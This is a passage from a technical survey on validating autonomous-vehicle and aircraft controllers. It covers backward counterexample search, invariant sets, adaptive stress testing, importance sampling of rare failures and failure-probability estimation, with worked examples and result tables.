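However, the backward search had an easier problem to solve. It needed only 1.00 to 1.08 steps on average, so most of its counterexamples begin a tenth of a second before the car enters the unsafe region. The search does not show that the car would ever get into such a tight situation. With a limit of 12,000 steps, the forward search took two to three minutes to find collisions for the PI and IDM controllers. In these runs, the cars drove for about 53 seconds before the situation became unsafe. The PI run began with both cars standing still, 5 m apart, an ordinary situation in a traffic jam.

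For the collision-avoidance controller, Koschi and colleagues also ran the backward search until the cars were at least 235 m apart, which took 16 minutes. In the resulting scenario, the follower starts at 42.9 m/s, 238 m behind a leader driving at 18.9 m/s. The follower enters the unsafe region after 5.3 s and later hits the leader at 2.7 m/s, although earlier braking would have prevented the collision. The long initial gap makes this a more convincing test, but the follower starts well above the controller's set speed of 30 m/s. A driver might have switched on the cruise control while going faster than that.

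The backward search also found a collision for the controller with the safety guarantee. The guarantee covered the controller's design, but an error in automatically generating the program code from that design caused the collision. After Koschi and colleagues corrected the error, the search found no more collisions.

### Starting at the edge of the safe region

The requirement "do not crash" is too easy to break. If a slow car cuts in directly in front of a fast one, no controller can prevent a collision. In *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018), Chou, Sahin and colleagues wanted starting states from which staying safe is difficult but possible.

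Chou and colleagues computed a controlled invariant set. From every state in such a set, the controller has an action that keeps the system in the set, whatever the disturbance. If the set contains no failure states, a suitable controller can keep the system safe forever. The largest such set consists of all states outside the unsafe region. They sampled starting states from its boundary, where a single bad action may be enough to lose the guarantee. The set doesn't depend on the controller under test, so the tester has to compute it only once.

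A test also needs a disturbance, such as a braking leader or a bend in the road. Chou and colleagues computed one by swapping the players' roles in what they call a dual game. Starting from the failure states P₀, they calculated

Pᵢ₊₁ = {x : for some disturbance d, F(x, u, d) ∈ Pᵢ for every permitted control u},

where F gives the next state. From any state in these sets, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. In a state outside them, the program uses a rule of thumb. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around the safe states and picks the disturbance that pushes the system furthest outward. If a poor controller lets the system drift into one of the sets, the dual game takes over and failure is certain.

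The dual game's sets form an inner approximation of the unsafe region, and the complement of the computed invariant set forms an outer approximation. The analysis does not determine whether states between the two are safe.

### Comma AI and the limits of edge starts

Chou and colleagues tried the method on open-source driving software from the start-up Comma AI. For cruise control, they required a time gap of at least 1.7 s and a distance of at least 4 m, along with limits on speed and force. The table shows how often the software broke at least one requirement.

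| Behaviour of the leading car | Starts inside the safe region | Starts on its boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 15% | 44% |
| Brakes as hard as the model allows | 29% | 48% |
| Follows the dual game and the ellipsoid rule | 29% | 48% |
| Settles at the desired speed of 20 m/s | 43% | 56% |

The software never crashed in these tests. However, it often followed too closely, even though its code aimed for a gap of more than 4 m.

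In the lane-keeping tests, Chou and colleagues changed one equation to suit their simulation. With this version, the car left its lane in at most 0.6% of runs that started inside the region and 3.8% of runs that started on the boundary. With the original version, the car left its lane in every run on a road shaped by the dual game and the ellipsoid rule. They caution that their simplified car model may not reflect how the software performs in a real car, so the results demonstrate the method more than they assess the product.

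Starts inside the region were sometimes harder than boundary starts. When the leader braked fully, one of Chou and colleagues' PI controllers crashed in 40% of runs from inside the region but only 29% from the boundary. A car that starts further back has room to accelerate towards its desired speed, so it may be going faster when it catches up with the slow leader. Boundary starts are better at exposing failures in the first moments of a run, but a tester who uses only boundary starts would miss some failures that build up slowly, since those can begin anywhere.

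Chou and colleagues also ran S-TaLiRo, a falsification tool, 100 times on Comma AI's cruise control, using random search. It found a violation in 68% of the runs, but the violation started inside the invariant set in only 51% of the runs. The tester could not tell from the set whether a better controller would have avoided the remaining quarter of the violations. When S-TaLiRo received only boundary starts, it found a violation in 58% of runs, and all of these violations were avoidable.

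The dual game guarantees a failure from its winning states, but it isn't necessarily faster. From 111 such states, S-TaLiRo found all the failures in 43 seconds, while the dual game took 170 seconds.

After testing, engineers can also use the invariant set to build a shield, which overrides the controller only when its next action could take the car out of the set.

### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing, a learning program plays the part of the environment. It controls the pedestrian or the sensor noise, for example, and learns to make the system under test fail in the most probable way. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, give it this reward at each step:

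- 0 if the system has reached a failure state;
- −∞ if time has run out without a failure;
- log P(a | s) otherwise, where P(a | s) is the probability of the environment's action a in state s.

The rewards add up over a run, and adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total is the most likely one that ends in failure. In the seven-state example, the route S, A, B, C, F has probability 0.004995 and a total reward of −5.30. The direct route from S to B has probability 0.0005 and a total of −7.60. A perfectly trained adversary would therefore always go through A and never report the direct route.

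Reinforcement learning needs thousands of simulation steps, which take a lot of computation if the simulator models the cameras, the vehicle dynamics and the full driving software in detail. Koren and colleagues therefore looked for a failure in a faster, simplified simulator and then used the backward algorithm to reproduce it in the detailed one. Salimans and Chen developed this algorithm in 2018 to learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a single demonstration.

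Here the demonstration is the failing run from the less detailed simulator. Training in the detailed simulator begins ten steps before the end of that run, so the adversary at first has to learn only the last few actions. Whenever a batch of training runs includes a failure, the starting point moves four steps earlier. When the starting point reaches the beginning of the run, the adversary has learned to cause the failure from there. Its actions are partly random during training, so it can depart from the demonstration when the two simulators differ.

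The backward algorithm requires an existing failure and never computes a predecessor. It takes its starting points from a recorded forward run, and every simulation runs forward, so only the order of training is backward.

Some failures in the low-fidelity simulator are spurious, caused by its inaccuracy rather than by a fault in the system under test. To filter them out, Koren and colleagues limit the training at each starting point. If the adversary hasn't caused a failure within that limit, the starting point still moves back, because the adversary may need a longer run to cause one. After five moves in a row without a failure, the program rejects the demonstration and tries the next. Rejection often takes little compute because runs that start near the end of the demonstration are short. It doesn't prove that the failure was spurious, since the adversary may have failed to learn it.

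### What the backward algorithm saved

In the test scenario, a car controlled by a modified intelligent driver model approached a crosswalk at 11.2 m/s while a pedestrian stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues ran four case studies, each with a less detailed simulator that differed from the detailed one in a single way: longer time steps, rounded numbers, no filter for tracking the pedestrian, or a much simpler perception system. The table shows the number of simulation steps before the first failure. "Pretrained" means that the adversary started with what it had learned in the less detailed simulator.

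| Difference | Detailed simulator only | Backward algorithm, from scratch | Backward algorithm, pretrained | Cheap steps in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| Rounding | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| Tracking filter | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
| Perception | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible | 100,000 |

In the first study, the backward algorithm took 45,360 steps in total, slightly more than the 44,800 needed without it. It saves time only because 25,600 of its steps were fast. In the tracking study, it replaced 26,200 detailed steps with 112,000 fast ones, which saves time if a fast step takes less than about 23% as long as a detailed one. Koren and colleagues report one figure for each method, with no range over repeated runs, so the exact savings are uncertain.

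They also connected the method to DriveSim, Nvidia's industrial driving simulator. After 265,450 steps that needed little computation, it found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours. At that speed, 44,800 steps would take about 110 hours. The system under test was still the simple driver model, so the run showed that the method works with an industrial simulator but didn't show whether it can find faults in industrial driving software.

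In other experiments, the pretrained adversary found no failure where one trained from scratch did. One possible reason is that training in the less detailed simulator had made its actions too predictable for it to explore the detailed one. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the pretrained adversary first and training one from scratch if it finds no failure.

The method searches for failures similar to those in the less detailed simulator, so it can miss others that occur only in the more detailed one. Koren and colleagues therefore warn against using it to estimate the total failure probability.

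### What the simulator has to provide

According to *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023), ordinary adaptive stress testing only requires a simulator to return to its starting state, carry out one step and report whether it led to failure, and indicate when a run is over. The simulator doesn't have to expose its internal state.

The backward methods also need to start the simulator in the middle of a scenario:

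| Method | Source of the starting states | Model or other information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backward tree | Guessed earlier states | Reversible equations of motion and a way to recognise unsafe states |
| Edge of the safe region | Boundary of a computed set | Equations of motion simple enough for set calculations, and limits on the disturbance |
| Backward algorithm | A recorded failing run | A failing run and probabilities for the environment's actions |

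None of the three requires the controller's source code, but the controller must be able to start from the chosen state. This can be difficult if the controller has a memory. For example, a tracking filter estimates a pedestrian's speed from earlier measurements. If the tester places the car and the pedestrian in a new state, the filter has no earlier measurements, and the controller's first decisions may differ from those it would make on the road. The tester therefore has to supply a plausible memory along with the positions and speeds.

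The backward algorithm takes its starting states from a recorded run, so it can work even with a simulator that can return only to the beginning. The tester repeats the recorded actions up to the desired moment, as Tappler and colleagues did with Super Mario. This adds steps to each training run, which uses up much of the saving. The other two methods can't do this because nobody knows a sequence of actions that leads to their starting states.

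### Replaying the scenario forward

A scenario found by searching backward is a candidate until the real controller has failed in it. In Koschi and colleagues' tree, the guessed acceleration may not be the one the controller would choose. Chou and colleagues' boundary states show where a mistake would be dangerous, but not whether the controller makes one. A failure found in a low-fidelity simulator may disappear in a more accurate one. In each case, the tester has to run the controller forward from the starting state, preferably in the most accurate simulator available.

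A replay that ends in failure doesn't show that the system can reach the starting state, so the cruise-control scenario with the excessive starting speed remains doubtful. To settle this, the tester has to extend the backward search to an ordinary situation or find a forward run that reaches the starting state.

### What newer tools use

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) divides current methods for finding dangerous traffic scenarios into two groups. One searches for failures with reinforcement learning, importance sampling or fuzzing. The other uses generative models trained on traffic data and steers them towards dangerous situations. Both have to find scenarios that expose failures but could plausibly happen.

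Adaptive stress testing is still used. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) covers it as a way to test ship systems. Other tools combine forward methods. *Dynasto* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to control the other vehicles and evolutionary search to choose where they start. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) first looks for conflicts between vehicles, then uses those conflicts to find a wider variety of collisions.

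Newer methods do not always outperform older ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with cross-entropy sampling, an older technique that repeatedly shifts its random choices towards the most successful ones. On a single-lane road, sampling found about 528 counterexamples per 1,000 simulations and reinforcement learning about 104. On a multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning found more, at 155 per 1,000 simulations to sampling's 118, but its simulations took 7.2 s each instead of 2.2 s. Sampling therefore found a counterexample every 19 seconds, and reinforcement learning every 47 seconds.

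Language models can also propose the tests. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) give a model the requirement, the names of the system's inputs and outputs, and the results of earlier simulations. The results include a robustness value, the margin by which a run met the requirement. In one benchmark, a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With full throttle only at the start, the car peaks at 119.6, a robustness of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and breaks the requirement. A language model can work out from the word "throttle" what to try in the first simulation, when a numerical optimiser has no information to go on. On six of 21 requirements, the language model typically found a violation at the first attempt. On 14 of the 21, it needed fewer simulations on average than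 the established tools.

*SaFeR* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on recorded data to approximate the largest region from which a car can avoid a collision, and it keeps its test scenarios within that region. The region serves the same purpose as Chou and colleagues' invariant set, but because it is learned, it lacks their guarantee.

Recent work has also returned to generating scenarios backward in time, using a model of traffic instead of random guesses. In *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026), Kim and Choi start with a recorded traffic scene and choose the moment when the speeds of vehicles around the target car are hardest to predict. They insert a new vehicle in contact with the target car at that moment. A neural network then reconstructs the new vehicle's path backward in half-second steps, taking the surrounding traffic into account.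 An earlier system, Adv-BMT, placed the new vehicle at random and always used the same collision time, which often produced implausible paths.

Kim and Choi trained their models on Waymo's motion dataset and tested the network on real vehicles whose past paths they knew. The best of its reconstructed paths was on average 0.26 m from the true one, compared with 0.42 m for the model behind Adv-BMT and 1.70 m when assuming constant speed. They also report that driving agents trained on the generated scenarios had 31% fewer collisions in dangerous situations.

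The network reconstructs only the inserted vehicle's past, so it avoids having to reverse the controller. But the collision is certain only if the target car keeps to its recorded path. A controller that detects the other vehicle may brake or swerve, and the tester has to run the controller forward through the scenario to find out whether it does.

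## When outcomes are random

A backprojection set contains every state from which failure is possible, however unlikely. This is useful when disturbances have a firm limit, as when ice reduces braking by at most 3 m/s², but many noise models have no limit. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the planning software of a self-driving truck by adding errors to the perceived position of a nearby vehicle. Errors along the road follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m plus 2% of the distance to the vehicle, or 2 m at 50 m. At that distance, an overestimate of 10 m or more has a probability of about 3 in 10 million at each step, and even ten in a row are possible. With noise like this, some sequence of errors leads to a collision from almost any state, so the backprojection set contains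 nearly every state.

A small change to the seven-state example has the same effect. Suppose that "left" in B usually leads to G but leads to C once in 10,000 attempts. The backprojection set of the policy that goes left now contains every state except G, just like that of the policy that goes right. B, A and S are now also in the unsafe region, so neither policy commits a fault. Yet from S, the policy that goes right fails in one run out of 182, while the policy that goes left fails in one out of 1.8 million.

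### Computing the failure probability backward

To tell such policies apart, the search has to give each state a number instead of a mark. Let v(s) be the failure probability from state s under the tested policy, and p(s′ | s) the probability that s′ follows s. Then

- v(s) = 1 if s is a failure state;
- v(s) = 0 if s is a safe end state;
- v(s) = sum over s′ of p(s′ | s) v(s′) otherwise.

The program starts with 1 for the failure states and 0 for all others, and applies the last line to every other state again and again. After k rounds, v(s) is the probability of failing within k steps. For the original example, with the policy that goes right in B, the rounds give these values:

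| Round | U | C | B | A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.005495 |

When the search computed sets, round 4 added nothing, because one route to failure is enough to put a state in the set. A failure probability has to include every route, so round 4 now adds the route through A, which accounts for ten elevenths of the probability.

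If the system can return to earlier states, the values may approach the right answer without ever reaching it. The program can stop when they hardly change, or solve the equations directly. Endless safe cycles need care because, for a state that always leads back to itself, the equation reduces to v = v, which any number satisfies. Starting from 0 gives the correct value.

The same recursion can compare actions. Taking the lowest value over all permitted actions in each state gives the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve. With the slippery "left", that minimum is 0.00005 in B, compared with 0.5 for going right.

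### Where the system came from

An engineer who finds the system in B may want to know how it got there. It probably came from A, since 91% of the runs that enter B come from A. The forward probabilities can be misleading here, because A leads to B in only 1% of cases and so looks like an unlikely source.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system entered s′ from s is

d(s) p(s′ | s) / sum over r of d(r) p(s′ | r),

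where d(s) is the average number of visits to s per run and r stands for each predecessor of s′. Every run visits S and 99.9% visit A, so B is entered from A with probability 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999 and from S with probability 0.001. A's share is 0.00999/0.01099, or 91%. If S led to B with probability 0.1 and to A with probability 0.9, A's share would be 0.009/0.109, or 8%, although A itself would behave exactly as before.

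Scaling the forward probabilities so that they add up to 1 doesn't solve the problem. It happens to work well for B, because nearly all runs visit both predecessors, but it fails for F. C leads to F with probability 0.5 and U does with probability 1, so scaling would assign two thirds of the failures to U, which no run from S visits. A program that traced failures back by choosing among the predecessors at random would pick U half the time. In a large system, it could waste almost all its samples on states that no run visits.

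The reversed probabilities therefore depend on the policy and the starting state as well as on the transitions. If the policy changes, the analyst has to recalculate how often each state is visited. This requires a forward calculation or counting visits in rollouts, because backward search can't supply these frequencies.

Multiplying a state's visits by its failure probability shows how much it contributes to failure. No run in the example visits a state twice, so the product is the probability that a run passes through the state and then fails.

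| State | Visits per run | Failure probability | Product | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1 | 0.005495 | 0.005495 | 100% |
| A | 0.999 | 0.005 | 0.004995 | 91% |
| B | 0.01099 | 0.5 | 0.005495 | 100% |
| C | 0.01099 | 0.5 | 0.005495 | 100% |
| U | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

U is certain to fail but contributes nothing. A has the lowest failure probability in the table, but 91% of failures pass through it. Ridder (2010), in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*, proves the corresponding formula for single transitions, in which the average number of times that failing runs go from s to s′ is d(s) p(s′ | s) v(s′).

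### Sampling only runs that fail

For debugging, the ideal simulator would produce only failing runs, each as often as it occurs among real failures. Once v is known, such a simulator is easy to build. It goes from s to s′ with probability

q(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) v(s′) / v(s)

instead of p(s′ | s). These probabilities add up to 1, because the recursion for v says that the numerators add up to v(s).

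This works because, for a run s₀, s₁, …, sₙ that ends in failure, the product of the new step probabilities contains the ratios v(s₁)/v(s₀), v(s₂)/v(s₁), and so on. These ratios multiply to v(sₙ)/v(s₀), which equals 1/v(s₀) because sₙ is a failure state. The run's new probability is therefore its original probability divided by the total probability of failure. A run that ends safely gets probability 0. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* contains this proof. Mathematicians call the construction Doob's h-transform, which *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) describes for continuous processes.

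In the example, the new simulator goes from S to A with probability 0.909 and directly from S to B with probability 0.091, a route that adaptive stress testing would miss. It always goes from A to B and from C to F.

The new simulator can also estimate the failure probability. Importance sampling gives each failing run a weight equal to its original probability divided by its probability in the new simulator, then averages the weights, counting safe runs as 0. Here every run has the weight 0.005495, so a single run gives the exact answer. But the analyst needs v to build the simulator, and v(S) is already the failure probability. Ridder notes this problem for systems with finitely many states, and *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) makes the same point more generally.

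A rough substitute still helps, because the weights correct for it. If the simulator chooses among the possible outcomes with equal probability, as in the fuzzing example, three runs in eight fail. Failing runs that go through A get a weight of about 0.04, those that fail directly get a weight of 0.002, and the average over all runs is again 0.005495. Reaching a standard error of a tenth of the failure probability takes about 560 of these runs, compared with 18,100 ordinary rollouts.

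Using a poor substitute simulator can be worse than using none. Suppose the simulator goes directly from S to B in 999 runs out of 1,000, and every run then ends in failure. In a test of 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that none goes through A. All 100 then fail with the same weight, and the estimate is 0.0005, which is eleven times too low. Since the runs all have the same weight, the analyst can't detect the error from variation between them. If one run does go through A, its weight is about 5, and the estimate is 0.05, which is nine times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

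One precaution is to draw a fraction ε of the runs from the original probabilities and calculate the weights for the mixture. No weight can then exceed 1/ε. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses a mixture so that every scenario keeps some probability. It tests a robot policy that fails about once in 2,800 ordinary rollouts.

The simulator can also learn q from its failures. In each round of the cross-entropy method, it sets the new transition probabilities to the weighted transition frequencies in its failing runs. Ridder proves that the ideal solution of this method is exactly q. He tested the method on a queue in which customers arrive 80% as fast as the server can serve them, estimating the probability that the queue grows to n customers before it empties. For n = 250, his formula gives a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²⁵. After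 ten rounds of learning, he estimated each such probability from 1,000 runs, and the relative error stayed bounded as n increased. But a queue has only one state variable, and most systems have far too many states to use a separate probability for each transition.

### Splitting a driving scene into pairs

In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer approximated v for a car that turns left from a side road onto a two-lane road. The tested car follows fixed rules, so all the randomness comes from the other vehicles. At each 0.18 s step, another vehicle drives normally with probability 0.976. Otherwise it speeds up or slows down unexpectedly, switches its turn signal, or changes its mind about turning.

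They divided position and speed into 15 values each. With two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, each vehicle has 900 possible states. Two vehicles have 810,000 combinations, few enough for the backward recursion, but five vehicles have about 590 trillion.

For the scene with five vehicles, they therefore solved four smaller problems, each with the tested car and one other vehicle. This gave four failure probabilities, v₁ to v₄, which they combined into an estimate for the whole scene:

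ṽ(s) = w₀(s) v_base(s) + w₁(s) v₁(s) + … + w₄(s) v₄(s).

A neural network learns the weights, which depend on the state and add up to 1. It also learns v_base, an estimate for situations that the pairs describe poorly, such as when the other vehicles affect each other. The network trains on simulated runs of the full scene that use the current ṽ for sampling, so the runs contain more failures as ṽ improves.

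The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Sampling method | Two vehicles | Five vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Approximated v | 16.7 | 22.2 |

In the larger scene, the approximated v produced about 200 times as many collisions as ordinary rollouts. In one collision, a car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the tested car pulled out too early.

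With an exact v, every run from a starting state where failure is possible would fail, and the failures would be as likely, on average, as those in ordinary rollouts. The failures that Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer found with an approximate v were less likely. In the larger scene, the average log-likelihood of their disturbances was −0.95, compared with −0.44 for failures in ordinary rollouts. Giving all disturbances equal probability produced a much lower average, −7.37, because the collisions depended on many rare disturbances. The approximation therefore finds fairly realistic failures, but not in their true proportions.

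The program also left out collisions that require two drivers to do something unexpected at the same moment, because it allowed only one vehicle to deviate at a time. This restriction reduced the combinations per step from 2,401, for four vehicles with seven options each, to 28. The experiments counted collisions but did not use the weights to estimate the failure probability, which the paper leaves to future work.

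### Learning to sample failures

Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, tried to avoid the division into pairs. In one of their two methods, a neural network learns the failure probability for each state and disturbance, and the program derives the sampling distribution from these probabilities. The other method, called policy gradient, directly adjusts the sampling distribution to make the observed failures more likely.

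Both methods were tested on a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright while random forces push it. The pendulum falls over in about one run in 50,000. After 50,000 runs, the policy-gradient method's estimate of this failure rate was off by an average of 10% in its best configuration with continuous disturbances, and the estimate from the method based on failure probabilities was off by 30%. Ordinary rollouts were off by about 100%, because 50,000 of them contained only one failure on average.

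Learning v is hard partly because its values are small. The sampling distribution depends on the ratio between v(s′) and v(s). If these are 0.00002 and 0.00001, a network that returns 0 for both makes a negligible squared error but loses the ratio the sampler needs. Corso and colleagues suspect a similar problem in another experiment, where they used learned failure probabilities only to reduce noise in policy-gradient training and results got worse. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) instead estimates the probabilities with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that needs relatively little data.

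The pendulum also provides an example of under-coverage. It can fall to the left or to the right, but a single sampler with continuous disturbances tended to learn only one direction. Its estimates were 51% too low on average, roughly as expected if half the failures were missing. With two samplers, each could specialise in one direction, and the estimates were only 4% too low on average. Mixing in runs with the original probabilities did not help, and Corso and colleagues suggest this is because those runs never produced a failure.

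Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, also learn the sampling distribution without computing v. Their method, SPAIS, keeps a collection of runs and repeats three steps:

1. Generate new runs with the current sampler.
2. Let each new run replace a stored one with a probability that depends on their weights. Runs that nearly fail also count a little, so the method can make progress before it has seen a failure.
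3. Adjust the sampler to make the stored runs more likely.

The weighted average over all generated runs gives the failure probability. The next table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value, with 50,000 runs per method.

| System | Steps | Failure probability | Ordinary rollouts | Cross-entropy | Policy gradient | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81 | 53 | 47 | 6 |
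| Car at a crosswalk | 100 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28 | 22 | 41 | 9 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54 | 26 | 91 | 18 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74 | 113 | 94 | 9 |

Ordinary rollouts would need roughly nine million runs to get within 6% on the pendulum. But the "true" value is itself an estimate from ten million rollouts, with about 196 pendulum failures and therefore a standard error of 7%. The comparison can't show whether SPAIS's error is smaller than that 7%. The policy gradient result is also close to what Corso and colleagues found with a single sampler on the same pendulum. They reduced the error to 10% by adding a second sampler, so some of SPAIS's advantage on the pendulum may come from comparing it with the weaker, single-sampler version.

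The learned samplers also show when a system is most vulnerable. The F-16's controller first rolls the wings level and then pulls up. SPAIS learned to increase the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delays the manoeuvre until it is too late. Delecki and colleagues hadn't programmed the method to target that moment.

### From an allowed failure probability to starting conditions

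The recursion can also show where a system may start if its failure probability must stay below a limit. In the seven-state example with a limit of 1%, S, A and G are acceptable starting states, but B and C are not. If the system might start in either A or B, the probability x of starting in B must be at most about 1%, because 0.5x + 0.005(1 − x) ≤ 0.01 requires x ≤ 0.0101.

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, apply this analysis to TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. They divide the taxiway into five strips and the aircraft's heading into three ranges, which gives 15 states. Failure means the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35° off course. For each state, they count how often the network outputs each position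 on a set of test images. The controller and the aircraft's motion are deterministic, so these counts determine all the transition probabilities.

They then divide the journey into scenarios, such as 20 steps in bright light or 20 steps in the dark. For each scenario they calculate b, a list of the failure probabilities from every state, and A, a table of the probabilities of ending in each of the other states. If a second scenario follows the first, the combined failure probabilities are

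b₁ + A₁b₂,

since the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or reaches some state from which it may fail in the second. This is the backward recursion in steps of 20. If x lists the probabilities of the possible starting states, the overall failure probability is x · b. The condition x · b ≤ ε therefore describes exactly the starting conditions that meet a limit of ε. Watson and colleagues map the acceptable starting states for limits of 30.5%, 5% and 1%.

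Preparing the TaxiNet scenarios took 80 seconds. The program could then combine them in any order with little extra work. PRISM, a standard program for checking probabilistic models, took 7 seconds to calculate the failure probabilities for two bright scenarios in a row but 482 seconds for 64.

The order of the scenarios may be unknown, because nobody can predict when the light will change. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a limit ε on the failure probability in each scenario that keeps holding from one scenario to the next. If the aircraft's starting condition meets the limit for every scenario, its condition afterwards must meet it too, provided the aircraft hasn't failed. The failure probability over k scenarios is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. In constant bright light, ε = 1% works, which gives at most 9.6% after ten scenarios. For any mixture of bright and dark, they use ε = 30.6%,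 which gives a bound of 67% after three scenarios. The true failure probability can be lower, because the bound assumes the worst starting condition each time.

In the second case study, a model racing car, the scenarios are straight sections, left turns and right turns. If the car starts a straight section in a condition with a failure probability of 0, it also ends the section in such a condition, so it stays safe on a straight of any length. With right turns added, the smallest useful limit found on the failure probability was 13% per section. Adding left turns as well raised it to 74%, which points the designer to left turns as the weakness.

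*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) addresses a similar problem. It uses importance sampling to certify a failure probability for a proposed set of starting states.

### Errors in the noise model

All these methods take the transition probabilities as given, so any error in them carries over to the failure probability.

How much it matters depends on where it occurs. If the true probability of some outcome s′ in state s is higher than in the model by δ, and that of another outcome r is lower by δ, the failure probability from the start changes by about

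d(s) × δ × (v(s′) − v(r)).

If A leads to B with probability 0.02 instead of 0.01, the failure probability from S nearly doubles, from 0.0055 to 0.0105. An error of the same size in C, with F following in 51% of cases instead of 50%, raises the failure probability from S by only 2%, because few runs reach C. An engineer who can take only a limited number of measurements should therefore take them at A.

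Errors in the estimated probabilities multiply if a failure requires several unlikely events. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer had no driving data and chose the probabilities of their disturbances by hand, giving sudden strong braking or acceleration a probability of 0.001 per step. If the real figure is 0.0001, a collision that requires two such events is 100 times less likely than in their model.

Probabilities based on data can also be wrong, especially for events missing from the data. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), an earlier study of TaxiNet, estimated its transition probabilities from 11,108 images. In the 398 images where the aircraft was in one of the two outermost strips, the network never placed it on the opposite side of the centreline, so the model gives this mistake a probability of 0. By the 3/p rule, 398 images without a mistake are compatible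 with a rate of up to 0.75%. The mistake would make the controller steer towards the edge, so its v(s′) is high, but the backward recursion leaves it out because its estimated probability is 0.

Combining data from different conditions causes another kind of error. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but 54% of dark ones. Watson and colleagues compared separate models for bright and dark conditions with a pooled model, which in effect draws the lighting at random at every step. The table shows the highest failure probability over two scenarios if the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead.

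| Lighting | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled model | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a sunny day and far too low for a night. Watson and colleagues advise treating even the separate figures with caution, because the model simplifies the real system. For example, it assumes that the network's errors are equally likely everywhere within a strip.

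Warner and colleagues treat their model of sensor noise as a safety requirement, which avoids having to measure the truck's sensors. They argue that if a real sensor's errors are no larger than the model allows, the truck should be at least as safe as in the simulation. In 2,000 ordinary simulations of another vehicle cutting in, the truck never collided, which puts the failure probability under this noise below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a second method, based on a diffusion model, caused one in 3% of 300 runs. Both methods are designed to choose noise that leads to collisions, so these percentages are not failure probabilities.

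Their requirement limits the size of the errors but not how long they last. The model draws a new error at each step, whereas a badly aligned sensor can make the same error for minutes. The probability of an error of at least two standard deviations in a given direction is 2.3%. The probability of five in a row is about 6 in a billion if the errors are independent, but still 2.3% if the first one persists. For a collision that requires five such errors in a row, the model's failure probability could be almost four million times too low, even though no single error is larger than the model allows.

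## When the agent does not see the full state

The definition of the unsafe region assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, which is rarely true of real agents. A state counts as safe if some action there rules out failure, but the agent may not know which action that is if its sensors make two different states look the same.

Suppose the seven-state example has an eighth state, D, which the agent can't tell apart from B. D's exits are swapped relative to B's, so "left" leads to C and "right" leads to G. Wherever the system used to enter B, it now enters B or D with equal probability.

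Backward search over states again finds that F, C and U are unsafe. B is safe because the agent can go left, and D is safe because it can go right. But the agent doesn't know which action it needs. If it goes left, it ends up in C half the time, and half of the runs from C fail, so the failure probability is 0.25. Going right or tossing a coin gives the same probability. About 1.1% of runs from S reach B or D, so one run in 364 fails whatever the agent does, even though the search classified S as safe.

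The definition of a fault also fails here. Going left in D is a fault, but an agent that went right instead would commit the corresponding fault in B.

### Searching over sets of possible states

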